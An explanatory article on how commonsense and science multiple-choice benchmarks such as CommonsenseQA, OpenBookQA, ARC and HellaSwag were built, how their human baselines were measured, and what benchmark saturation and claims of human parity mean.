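# Human-level scores on multiple-choice commonsense and science tests: benchmark saturation and the meaning of a human ceiling

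## How the question sets were built and what their scores mean

CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, both published in 2018, are sets of multiple-choice questions for testing language models, the programs behind chatbots. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science. Each came with a human score, the share of questions that people answer correctly, and the models of 2018 scored far below it. Language models have since matched the human score on many tests and exceeded it on some. Whether this makes them comparable to people depends a good deal on where the questions and the human scores came from.

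One question in CommonsenseQA is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The five options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom, and the correct answer is bridge. A question in OpenBookQA is "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?" The four options are a pair of new jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, cotton candy at a store and a cotton hat by Calvin Klein. The correct answer is the spoon, because steel is a metal and metals conduct heat.

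Each question set has an answer key, which lists the options counted as correct (often called gold labels). The wrong options are called distractors. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a respondent's choice matches the key. Because keys contain mistakes, this differs slightly from the share the respondent got right. The chance level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 20% with five options and 25% with four. A human baseline is the accuracy of a specific group of people on a specific sample of the questions, with their answers combined by a specific method. It becomes a human ceiling when someone treats it as the highest meaningful score. A test has reached saturation when the best models score so close together, near the highest score any of them has reached, that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

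### CommonsenseQA

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, wanted questions that people could answer without reading anything first. They started from ConceptNet, a database of 32 million entries that link concepts by named relations, such as "gambler, CapableOf, lose money". They removed entries with the vaguest relations or relations that other researchers had already studied heavily, entries with long phrases or foreign words, and entries whose two concepts had nearly the same spelling. This left 236,208 entries and 22 relations. They then grouped the entries so that each group linked one source concept to three target concepts by the same relation. For instance, AtLocation links river to waterfall, bridge and valley.

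Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, wrote three questions for each group, one per target. Each question had to mention the source concept and fit its target but not the other two. Workers could not use giveaway words, such as "open" in a question whose answer is "door". The writer then added two more distractors, one picked from ConceptNet and one invented. The invented one was supposed to look plausible but be easy for a person to dismiss. In the river question, the added distractors are "stream" and "bottom".

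Much of the difficulty for machines comes from the wrong answer choices. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 55.9%, the highest of the systems Talmor and colleagues tested. When they replaced the wrong choices with random concepts, BERT scored 92.3%.

Two other workers then tried each question, and either chose an option or marked the question as unanswerable. A question stayed in if at least one of them chose the option in the key. This check removed 15% of the questions, but it was lenient. Two people guessing blindly among five options would let a question through 36% of the time (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), so a question with no definite answer has a fair chance of staying in unless someone flags it. The final set contains 12,247 of the 16,242 questions that workers wrote.

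The questions cover a narrower range of common sense than the name suggests, and many of them test knowledge of where things are. Ten of the 122 writers wrote more than 85% of the questions. Nearly half of the questions were built from the AtLocation relation, and when Talmor and colleagues labelled a sample of 100 by hand, 41 required knowledge of what is found near what.

### OpenBookQA

OpenBookQA imitates an open-book exam. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, and *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) describes how workers turned it into questions. A worker received a random fact, such as "metal conducts heat", and had to think of a second, commonly known fact to go with it, such as "steel is a metal". The worker then derived something new from the two facts and turned it into a question with one right option and three wrong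 ones. Software checked that each question had four options of similar length, with no negations.

Next, two simple programs tried to answer the question. A retrieval solver searches a large body of text for a sentence that resembles the question joined to one of the options. A word-association solver picks the option whose words appear most often with the question's words. If either program chose the right answer, or if the top three sentences from the search were enough to answer the question, the worker had to edit it and try again.

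Five new workers then answered each question the programs had answered wrongly, and the question stayed only if at least four of them were right. Of 8,140 questions, 2,183 failed, which left 5,957. An expert also went over the 1,000 questions set aside for development and testing. The check by workers was far stricter than the one used for CommonsenseQA. Blind guessing would pass a question about 1.6% of the time, compared with 36% for CommonsenseQA. Still, not every question worked as intended. In a sample of 100, Mihaylov and colleagues found 21 that did not need the science fact. For example, anyone can say that clouds on a rainy day are gray without recalling that clouds produce rain.

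The check also raises any human accuracy figure calculated from the same answers. Every surviving question had at least four right answers out of five, so those workers' accuracy on the finished set must be at least 80%, however they did on the 8,140 questions checked. Mihaylov and colleagues recognized this problem, noting that if they had kept only questions that all five workers got right, it would plainly be wrong to claim 100% human accuracy. They estimate human accuracy on the test questions at 91.7%.

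Filtering the questions with the two programs also lowered the scores of similar systems. Three existing systems for science questions scored between 17.9% and 23.4% on the test, below the 25% expected from random guessing. To score below chance, a system has to favour wrong options, and the filter had selected questions on which programs of this type do so. Mihaylov and colleagues give the same explanation, noting that the systems used text and searches similar to those of the two programs.

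### ARC, HellaSwag and two relatives

The questions in ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, are older than any plan to test machines with them. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 questions from real school science exams, for pupils of about 8 to 13. They ran a retrieval solver and a word-association solver on all of them and put the 2,590 questions that both missed into a Challenge Set. The other 5,197 became the Easy Set. The word-association solver scores a pair of terms x and y by their pointwise mutual information,

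PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where p(x, y) is the probability that the two occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. "Barometer" and "pressure" keep close company, so a question about what a barometer measures went into the Easy Set. A question about which property of a mineral one can determine by looking went into the Challenge Set. The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs unusually often with "hardness", which is a distractor.

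"Challenge" therefore means hard for two particular programs, not for children. Eighth-grade exams supplied 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set, and the shares from other grades match nearly as well. Even for the programs, difficulty depends on the text they search. When Clark and colleagues gave the retrieval solver a different body of text, its score on the Challenge Set rose from 1% to 20%. They estimated from a sample that this text mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, likewise found that the text often contains enough to answer a question even when simple retrieval returns irrelevant sentences.

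Each HellaSwag question gives the start of a video caption or how-to article and four endings, and the task is to pick what comes next. The right ending is the one from the original text, and a language model wrote the other three. In one question, a bearded man is talking to a camera. One of the wrong endings has him eating on a ladder, and the right one has him pick up a razor and shave.

The method for choosing the wrong endings, adversarial filtering, goes back to an earlier set, *SWAG* (2018). It keeps only the material that a chosen model gets wrong. For SWAG, the filter was a group of small models that used stylistic features such as sentence length and common words, and filtering lowered their accuracy from 60% to nearly chance. But BERT, a larger model, soon reached 86% on SWAG, where people score 88%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) therefore used BERT as the filter for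 *HellaSwag*. They trained it on one part of the data to tell real endings from machine-written ones, ran it on the rest, and replaced the fakes it easily identified with new ones. They repeated this with a new split each time until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.

Workers looked at each beginning with six endings, and Zellers and colleagues replaced the machine-written endings that the workers found realistic. They disqualified workers who tended to prefer machine-written endings to the real ones, then kept the 70,000 beginnings on which workers agreed best. Human scores on the video captions rose from 60% before these rounds to 94% afterwards.

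*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) and *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) are related sets. Each *WinoGrande* question asks which of two names or things fills a blank in a short passage. The questions had to pass a check by three workers and then a filter using RoBERTa, a strengthened version of BERT. Each *PIQA* question asks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work. Questions on which people disagreed were removed, and the rest were filtered using BERT.

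| Set | Options | Program used as filter | Check by people | Human baseline | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | none | 1 of 2 right | 88.9% | 55.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | retrieval, word association | 4 of 5 right | 91.7% | about 50% |
| ARC Challenge | usually 4 | retrieval, word association | none (exam questions) | none given | 27.1% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | BERT | several rounds, best-agreed kept | 95.6% | 47.3% |
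| WinoGrande | 2 | RoBERTa | 2 of 3 right | 94.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | 2 | BERT | low agreement removed | 94.9% | 77.1% |

### A gap by construction

Most rows of the table show people far ahead of machines. The way the questions were selected created some of that gap before anyone tested a model. Suppose a person and a machine are equally accurate, each answering 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If we keep only the questions that the person got right and the machine got wrong, about 210 remain (0.7 × 0.3 × 1,000), and the person scores 100% on them while the machine scores zero. The opposite selection rule also leaves about 210 questions, with the scores reversed.

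Real filters are milder than this, because the people who supply the baseline are usually not the people who checked the questions, and the models under test usually differ from the filter. Part of the gap still carries over, because people tend to answer similarly to one another, as do programs. CommonsenseQA is a partial exception because it has no machine filter. Its gap comes more from the distractors and from the removal of questions that both checkers missed.

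There is a serious case for filtering all the same. Workers who write thousands of questions fall into habits, and these leave dataset artefacts, regularities that hint at the right option. One rejected WinoGrande pair concerns William, who could climb only the beginners' walls, and Jason, who climbed the advanced ones. Asked who was very weak, a program need only match a bad quality to the man who did badly. WinoGrande and PIQA hunt for such patterns with an algorithm called AFLite. It uses a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the set. A question's predictability score is

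(correct predictions by classifiers that did not train on it) / (all predictions by classifiers that did not train on it).

The algorithm deletes the most predictable questions and repeats the process. In each round for WinoGrande, it trained 64 classifiers and removed up to 500 questions with a predictability score of at least 0.75. This reduced the set from about 47,000 questions to 12,282.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to a large set of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy stayed high. A model trained on the filtered pairs also did better on some outside tests than one trained on all the pairs. On a test where relying on overlapping words leads to wrong answers, it scored 46.3%, against 28.2% for the other model.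 The filter had therefore removed something that was holding models back, and the drop in their scores was not entirely an artifact of the filtering.

Adversarial filtering lowers some models' scores more than others'. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four question sets with each of 18 models. Filtering with a strong model could turn a set on which most models scored 80 to 90% into one on which none scored above 45%. Scores fell most for models that shared their origin with the filter, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators also disagreed on an unusual number of the remaining questions. PIQA shows a smaller effect of the same kind. BERT was the filter, and it scored below the older GPT, which it beat on most other tests. But BERT was also the filter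 for HellaSwag and still had the best score of any model there, so the filter model is not always at a disadvantage.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue against filtering a test to keep the questions a model gets wrong. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up entirely of those mistakes, and that score would reveal little about its ability. Another model could then rank first merely by making different mistakes. Filtering can also remove all the questions that test a skill the filter model has mastered, even if the task requires that skill.

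This mainly makes the early scores less informative. BERT's score of 47%, compared with 95.6% for humans, is poor evidence of how far BERT trailed people at guessing what happens next. A later model's score of 95% is much less affected, since that model correctly answers questions that BERT got wrong. But the later model has matched human performance only on questions chosen because people agree on the answers.

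### Four meanings of a human ceiling

The average person's score is what a randomly chosen member of some population would get. Mihaylov and colleagues try to estimate this for OpenBookQA. They suppose that each question q has a probability p_q that a random worker answers it correctly, and they define human accuracy as the mean of p_q over the set. This is an odd choice of ceiling, because many ordinary people will score above it.

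A majority vote scores a group by the answer that most of its members chose, and it usually beats the average member. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Voting does not help if they all misread a question the same way. The human baselines for CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and PIQA are majority votes. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues counted only the votes of workers who scored at least 90% on a qualifying task, and still thought it quite reasonable to expect that machines would one day surpass the result. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the "human" row of SuperGLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, averages individual scores on one task and uses majority votes on most others. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level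 Queries* (2025) defines "human" performance as that of an imaginary participant who gets the 80th-percentile score across 20 attempts on each problem.

Chess used an expert ceiling, since the machine had to beat Garry Kasparov rather than an average player. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in running research experiments, does the same. At least two specialists attempt each task after several hours of paid reading, and the best attempt sets the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that people without enough time, tools or incentive will produce an artificially low baseline. It is hard to say who the experts in common sense would be. PIQA removed questions with low agreement, and these were often sound questions that required specialist knowledge, such as woodworking terms. Experts therefore have little room to outscore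 other people on the questions that remain.

The answer-key ceiling is the score of a respondent who always gives the best answer, given the errors and ambiguities in the key. It does not depend on how well people perform. If 30 keys out of 1,000 are wrong, that respondent gets 97%, and a score of 98% requires agreeing with at least ten of the errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a set of telephone recordings for detecting when a speaker has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are accurate. It notes that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes, and that the estimate rests on 197 clips and one listener. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) goes further, with a fixed rule that a score clearly above the ceiling is treated as a sign of a misjudged ceiling, leaked answers or mismatched procedures, and never as superhuman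 performance.

Bowman and Dahl explain how a model can legitimately outscore people. Where reasonable people disagree, each person gives their own judgement, but a model trained on thousands of labelled examples can predict the answer annotators usually give. It may then outscore every annotator without understanding the questions any better. Bowman and Dahl also hold that nobody can measure a task's true upper limit. The human baseline does not reveal it, because people's errors can have several causes. The majority of five workers scored 88.9% on a sample from CommonsenseQA, but that score doesn't show whether the errors came from carelessness, real disagreement or a faulty key.

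### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. This definition doesn't require human-level scores, since models above the human baseline can still differ enough for a test to rank them. Models can also score alike for other reasons, perhaps because they share a weakness. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may score clearly higher than they do.

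Their index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

S = exp(−R²)

R is the spread among the leading scores divided by the spread expected from noise, and S approaches 1 as those scores converge. For a test of 500 questions, the size of OpenBookQA's, with a top score of 95% and a fifth-highest score of 93%, R is 0.28 and S is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation.

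The verdict depends on using √n in the denominator, where ordinary statistics would use n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large tests would not dominate the comparison. With n, the same two scores give S = 0.17, which counts as low. They report that switching to n barely changes the order of the tests but leaves only 18% of them in the same category. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking tests than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to creative-writing tests as well. Of the 60 tests that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 showed saturation, and the share was higher among older tests.

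## What the published scores show

The best score on CommonsenseQA rose from 55.9% in 2018 to 89.4% in 2021, half a point above the human baseline. The best score on OpenBookQA rose from about 50% to 97.2%, against a human baseline of about 92%. The early and recent scores are hard to compare because fine-tuned models set the early records, while the highest recent scores come mostly from prompted models. A fine-tuned model has had extra training on the benchmark's own questions and answers, usually thousands of them. A prompted model receives only the question, with instructions and often a few worked examples.

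### CommonsenseQA from BERT to KEAR

BERT's 55.9% depended partly on how Talmor and colleagues divided the questions into a training part and a test part. They divided them at random, so a concept such as "river" often appears in both parts with different answers. When they kept all the questions about a concept in the same part, BERT scored 63.6%. They attribute the lower score under the random division to the network memorizing which answer goes with which concept. They made the random division the main one because it was harder.

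They also estimated that BERT would score roughly 75% if trained on 100,000 questions, about ten times as many as they had. Better models reached that level without the extra questions. RoBERTa came close with 72.1% in 2019, and T5, a much larger Google model, passed it with 78.1%. By 2021 the leading system, DEKCOR, had scored 83.3%.

In December 2021 a team at Microsoft announced that its system, KEAR, had passed the human baseline on CommonsenseQA. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes how KEAR adds retrieved text to a language model's input without changing the model's design. For each option, KEAR looks in ConceptNet for a link between the option and the question's main concept, such as "dog desires bone", and takes definitions of both from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. It also retrieves the ten most similar questions, with their correct answers,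 from the training questions of CommonsenseQA and, in some versions, of up to 16 related datasets. The language model scores each option using this text and the question, and KEAR chooses the option with the highest score.

Xu and colleagues measured how much each addition improved accuracy on the development questions, a part of the set with public answers that researchers use for tuning. Their best language model, DeBERTaV3-large, scored 84.6% with no added text. Definitions alone raised this to 85.1%, ConceptNet alone to 86.7% and similar training questions alone to 87.1%. All three together raised it to 91.2%, a larger gain than the three separate gains combined. A fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 73.0%, despite having roughly 400 times as many parameters as DeBERTaV3-large.

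Xu and colleagues set the record by training 48 versions of KEAR, ranking them on the development questions and taking a majority vote of the best 39. The vote scored 89.4% on the test, above the human baseline of 88.9%, while the best single model scored 86.1%. Microsoft announced in *Azure AI milestone* that KEAR performs better than people. The human baseline is also a majority vote, but it uses only five workers per question, and 39 models have more chances to cancel out one another's mistakes. The half-point margin is about six of the 1,140 test questions, and the human baseline comes from a sample of only 100.

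### The ConceptNet warning

The official results page, TAU NLP's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*, warns that using ConceptNet may help a system filter out the distractor that a worker wrote, "potentially reducing the problem to a 4-way multi-choice".

In ConceptNet, the same relation links the correct answer and three of the distractors to the question's main concept. The distractor that a worker invented usually has no such link. A program with access to ConceptNet can look for the unlinked option and discard it without knowing anything about the question's subject. Guessing at random among the other four then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 20%.

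KEAR's way of looking things up makes the odd option easy to spot. When ConceptNet has a direct link between the question's concept and the option, KEAR adds that link to the text. When there is none, it adds some other fact about the option, choosing the one with the highest value of

s = w × N / N_r,

where w is ConceptNet's confidence in the fact, N is the number of facts that start from the option, and N_r is the number of those with the same relation. The formula favours unusual relations. Whichever fact it selects, the text for the worker's option will tend to look different from the text for the other four.

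Both examples that Xu and colleagues give follow this pattern. One question is "What is a treat that your dog will enjoy?", with the options salad, petted, affection, bone and lots of attention. ConceptNet lists every option except salad as something a dog desires. The entry for salad is probably missing because a worker made that option up, but Xu and colleagues interpret its absence as knowledge that dogs do not desire salad. The other question is "What has a surface with many sides?" ConceptNet links "surface" to tetrahedron, object, geometry problem and lake, but not to triangle. In both cases, the database eliminates one option and does not distinguish among the other four.

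DeBERTaV3-large got 15.4% of the development questions wrong without any added text. If its mistakes fell evenly on the four distractors, the worker's distractor would account for about 3.9 points, and discarding it could win back at most that much. Adding ConceptNet gained 2.1 points, so elimination could explain the whole gain, but these figures don't show that it does. Elimination can't fully explain the dog question, because Microsoft reports that DeBERTa's wrong choice without help was "lots of attention", which ConceptNet does link to dogs. The training question that KEAR found, "What do dogs like to eat?", with the answer "bones", is a more likely source of help. Still, the margin over the human baseline is so small that removing an unfair advantage of one point would erase it.

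### Later scores, and a problem in comparing them

The highest later score is 90.4%, from a prompted model, PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. It is listed in HyperAI's online results table, *common sense reasoning on commonsenseqa*. PaLM 2 was given a few worked examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering. It answered each question several times, and its final answer was also chosen by majority vote, in this case among the model's own answers. Earlier prompted models scored far lower in the same table, with GPT-J at 36.6% and BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, at 64.2%.

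PaLM 2's 90.4% and KEAR's 89.4% probably come from different questions, so they may not be directly comparable. The answers to the test questions are secret, so researchers who want a quick result use the development questions, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) did. Scores on the development questions are consistently higher. Xu and colleagues list RoBERTa at 76.7% on the development questions and 72.1% on the test, and T5 at 83.5% and 78.1%. Their own best single model fell from 91.2% to 86.1%, and their vote of 39 models fell from 93.4% to 89.4%. Some drop is expected because developers keep whichever version does best on the development questions, but a drop of four or five points every time suggests that the test questions are also somewhat harder.

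HyperAI's table mixes development and test scores, listing KEAR at 91.2% (development) and RoBERTa at 72.1% (test). If PaLM 2's figure is a development score, it is slightly below that of a single KEAR model, which did not reach the human baseline on the test. None of these sources gives a test score above 88.9% for a single model. This is weak evidence of what today's models can do, since they are far stronger than PaLM 2 and their makers have little reason to submit them to a leaderboard from 2018.

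The line between fine-tuned and prompted models is also not always clear, because a prompted model may already have been trained on the benchmark. FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, had training data that explicitly included both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, so prompting it with a CommonsenseQA question in effect tests a fine-tuned model.

### OpenBookQA, ARC and HellaSwag

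OpenBookQA's scores rose quickly at first. Mihaylov and colleagues reported about 50% in September 2018. Ten months later, Banerjee, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Careful Selection of Knowledge to solve Open Book Question Answering*, reached 72.0%, 11.6 points above the previous best. They combined language models with a search for the knowledge missing from each question, then ranked and weighted the results. The dataset's official page, Allen Institute for AI's *OpenBookQA Dataset* (2018), lists two later systems among the top public submissions. Both use the largest version of T5, with added knowledge from a search or a database.

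Prompted models have since scored well above the human baseline. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the top score on Stanford University's HELM Lite leaderboard, at 97.2%. On 500 test questions, that means 14 answers differed from the answer key.

This result beats the human score more clearly than KEAR's does, but the human score is easier to beat. The 91.7% for OpenBookQA is an average worker's score, whereas the 88.9% for CommonsenseQA comes from a vote. A majority vote of the workers who checked OpenBookQA's questions would score 100%, since at least four of the five answered each retained question correctly. That would not be a fair baseline, but it shows that a model can score five points above people or three points below them on the same 500 questions, depending on how one combines the people's answers.

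| Set | Year | System | Method | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | BERT-large | fine-tuned | test | 55.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | test | 72.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2021 | DEKCOR, several models combined | fine-tuned | test | 83.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2021 | KEAR, single model | fine-tuned | test | 86.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 2021 | KEAR, vote of 39 models | fine-tuned | test | 89.4% |
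| CommonsenseQA | 2023 | PaLM 2 | prompted | probably development | 90.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 2018 | first neural networks | trained on the set | test | about 50% |
| OpenBookQA | 2019 | Banerjee and colleagues | fine-tuned | test | 72.0% |
| OpenBookQA | by 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted | test | 97.2% |

When ARC came out in 2018, the best score on its Challenge Set was 27.1%. Within months, a network that Mihaylov and colleagues built for OpenBookQA raised it to 33.87%. The best score on HellaSwag started at 47.3%, set by BERT in 2019. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with prompting, scored 96.3% on ARC-Challenge and 95.3% on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag score is 0.3 points below the human baseline of 95.6%, while ARC has no human baseline.

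### Who still uses these tests

The companies with the strongest models have been moving to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, two other ageing tests, and notes that recent reports tend to use newer ones such as Humanity's Last Exam. It cautions that a missing score is weak evidence of saturation, since a developer may drop a test because of its cost or an unflattering result. It doesn't cover CommonsenseQA or OpenBookQA, but both are older than MMLU and MATH-500, so these companies have probably stopped reporting scores on them too.

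Researchers who build smaller or more specialized models still use the old sets routinely. *RedSage* (2026), which reports on a cybersecurity language model, includes ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and calls the former "a strong discriminator of reasoning beyond surface cues". That description was fair in 2018, when the surface cues were those used by two simple programs. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses all four sets to check models after their initial training. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) compares language model designs on HellaSwag, ARC and OpenBookQA, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) includes the same three among its 26 benchmarks.

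These tests still work for comparing small models, even if they are useless for comparing the best ones. *General Decision Models* (2026) ran CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag on samples of 200 questions. Within one group of eight models, scores ranged from 17% to 82% on CommonsenseQA and from 19.5% to 95.5% on HellaSwag. A score near 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of almost three points, so the samples are too small to rank models with close scores, but they easily separate a model that is guessing from one that isn't.

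The new scores don't extend the old series. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* uses cloze scoring, which doesn't list the options together in the prompt. It calculates how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This is a different task from picking a letter out of a list, so a score of 60% on one may not correspond to 60% on the other.

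### How close together the best scores are

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap expected from noise. The noise term contains n^α, where n is the test's length and α sets how much the expected noise shrinks as the test gets longer. The default version uses α = 0.5, which gives √n, and the textbook formula uses α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high from 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, and low from 0.01 to 0.3.

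Suppose the top five models score between 91% and 93% on a test of 1,140 questions, the same size as CommonsenseQA's. With the default exponent, the denominator of R is 0.066, so R is 0.02 / 0.066 = 0.30 and the index is 0.91, which is very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues calculate a similar index, 0.92, for MATH-500, where the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. For the hypothetical test, an exponent of 1 reduces the denominator to 0.011, which raises R to 1.76 and lowers the index to 0.05, which is low saturation.

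The two results differ so much because √1,140 is about 34. The default exponent treats the test as if it had 34 questions, too few for a two-point gap to mean anything. On 1,140 questions, a two-point gap is 23 questions. That is still not quite enough to call one model better by the usual standard, which requires R to exceed 1.96. Akhtar and colleagues mention the same threshold, but it corresponds to an index of only 0.02. Most of the range they label "low saturation" therefore consists of tests whose first and fifth models can't be statistically distinguished by that threshold.

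The verdict of "alike" also calls for caution because the formula treats the two scores as independent, although the models answer the same questions. If the 93% model misses 80 questions and the 91% model misses those 80 and 23 more, the first is plainly better on this test. If their mistakes are unrelated, the 23-question gap could well be luck. Leaderboards publish only the totals, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

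To check how much their choices matter, Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index for all 60 tests with other settings. They then measured how closely the new order of the tests matched the original (by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order) and what share of tests kept their label.

| Change from the default | Rank correlation | Tests with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Third-best score in place of the fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
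| α = 0 (length of the test ignored) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 (textbook formula) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The count of 29 saturated tests therefore depends on the exponent. The comparisons between kinds of test depend on it less, because they rely mainly on the order.

Saturation was only somewhat more common among older tests. It affected 54.5% of tests more than five years old and 42.9% of those published in the previous two years, and the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. But when Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one statistical model, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The number of questions matters partly because it is part of the index's formula. With the same scores of 91% and 93%, a test of 10,000 questions has a default index of 0.76 instead of 0.91.

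Keeping the test questions private did not seem to slow saturation, though four private tests are too few to rule out a real benefit. The test answers for CommonsenseQA are secret, for example, yet scores reached the human baseline in three years. The evidence on answer format is stronger. Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 tests with fixed options, such as multiple choice, with 31 free-answer tests of similar age and found no meaningful difference in saturation. Tests written by experts did take longer to saturate than others of comparable age.

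Akhtar and colleagues left human baselines out of the index because many tests have none, thorough ones are often impossible to obtain, and existing ones were measured inconsistently. The history of CommonsenseQA supports their decision. When KEAR passed the human baseline, the five best systems in Xu and colleagues' list scored 89.4%, 83.3%, 81.8%, 80.9% and 80.0%. The index for these scores is 0.31 with the default exponent and practically zero with an exponent of 1. The leading systems were therefore still easy to tell apart by their scores, even though the best one had passed the human baseline.

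The best models' scores can also bunch together well below 100%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives two examples, Natural Questions and QuAC, which both ask questions about Wikipedia articles, and attributes the bunching to ambiguity in the questions. If that is right, better models will not score much higher, because the questions limit the highest observed score more than the models' ability does.

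### Why a score is high

A high score can come from ability or from exposure to the test, and the score alone doesn't show which. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a study of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, attributes saturation to both better models and the likely presence of test sets in training data, and asks whether passing a test demonstrates reasoning at all. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* describes small T5 models that were deliberately trained on test data. They scored between 98.0% and 99.6% on OpenBookQA, and all of them would have ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is not evidence that Claude had seen the answers, but someone who saw only the leaderboard would have concluded that the T5 models were better.

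Even an accurate score averages over very different kinds of questions. Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 development questions by hand to see where BERT succeeded. It was right on 77.7% of those with a surface clue, such as one that mentions laughing and asks what someone has a good sense of (humor). It was right on 23.8% of those where the answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met one of them. One such question asks how to enjoy something cool and sweet on a hot day, with "eat ice cream" as the answer and "fresh cake" as a distractor. Some of these groups contain about two dozen questions or fewer, so the percentages are rough, but they show that BERT's overall 56% came disproportionately from questions with surface clues.

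Xu and colleagues published no such breakdown for KEAR, so its 89.4% score does not show whether ConceptNet supplied knowledge or exposed a distractor. They could have found out by separately scoring the questions where the worker's invented option happens to have its own ConceptNet link. On those questions, a missing link cannot expose that option as a distractor, so any gain from ConceptNet would have to come from the knowledge it contains.

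## How human accuracy was measured

To measure human accuracy on CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues drew 100 questions at random and had five Mechanical Turk workers answer each one. The workers had not helped write the questions and did not have to pass a qualification test. None had "master" status, which Amazon gives to workers with a good record. The answer chosen by most of the five workers matched the key 88.9% of the time.

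Another 100 questions would have given a somewhat different score. If people score p on n randomly drawn questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

With p = 0.889 and n = 100, the margin of error is 6.2 points, so a majority vote of the same kind might score from about 83% to 95% on the whole set. KEAR's lead over the baseline was half a point. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 15,000 questions, more than the 12,247 in the set. The best score before KEAR's, 83.3%, was already within the range, and PaLM 2's 90.4% still is. These figures can't show when models matched people on CommonsenseQA, or even whether they had by 2023.

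Giving people and models the same questions would have helped, because neither side could then score higher by getting easier questions. The gap between their scores would depend only on the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong. Even then, a half-point gap could have been due to chance. If 120 of the test's 1,140 questions were of this kind, chance alone could produce a gap of about 21 questions, or 1.9 points.

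The figure of 88.9% is also slightly odd, because a majority vote on 100 questions should give a whole-number percentage, such as 88% or 89%. Talmor and colleagues don't explain the decimal. Five voters choosing among five options can tie, and they may have left out the tied questions. Getting 88 right out of 99 gives 88.9%, and so does 80 out of 90. They may also have given partial credit for ties. These explanations are guesses, but how ties were handled could matter. If ten questions had no winner, counting them as wrong would lower the human score to 80%.

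### OpenBookQA and its reused votes

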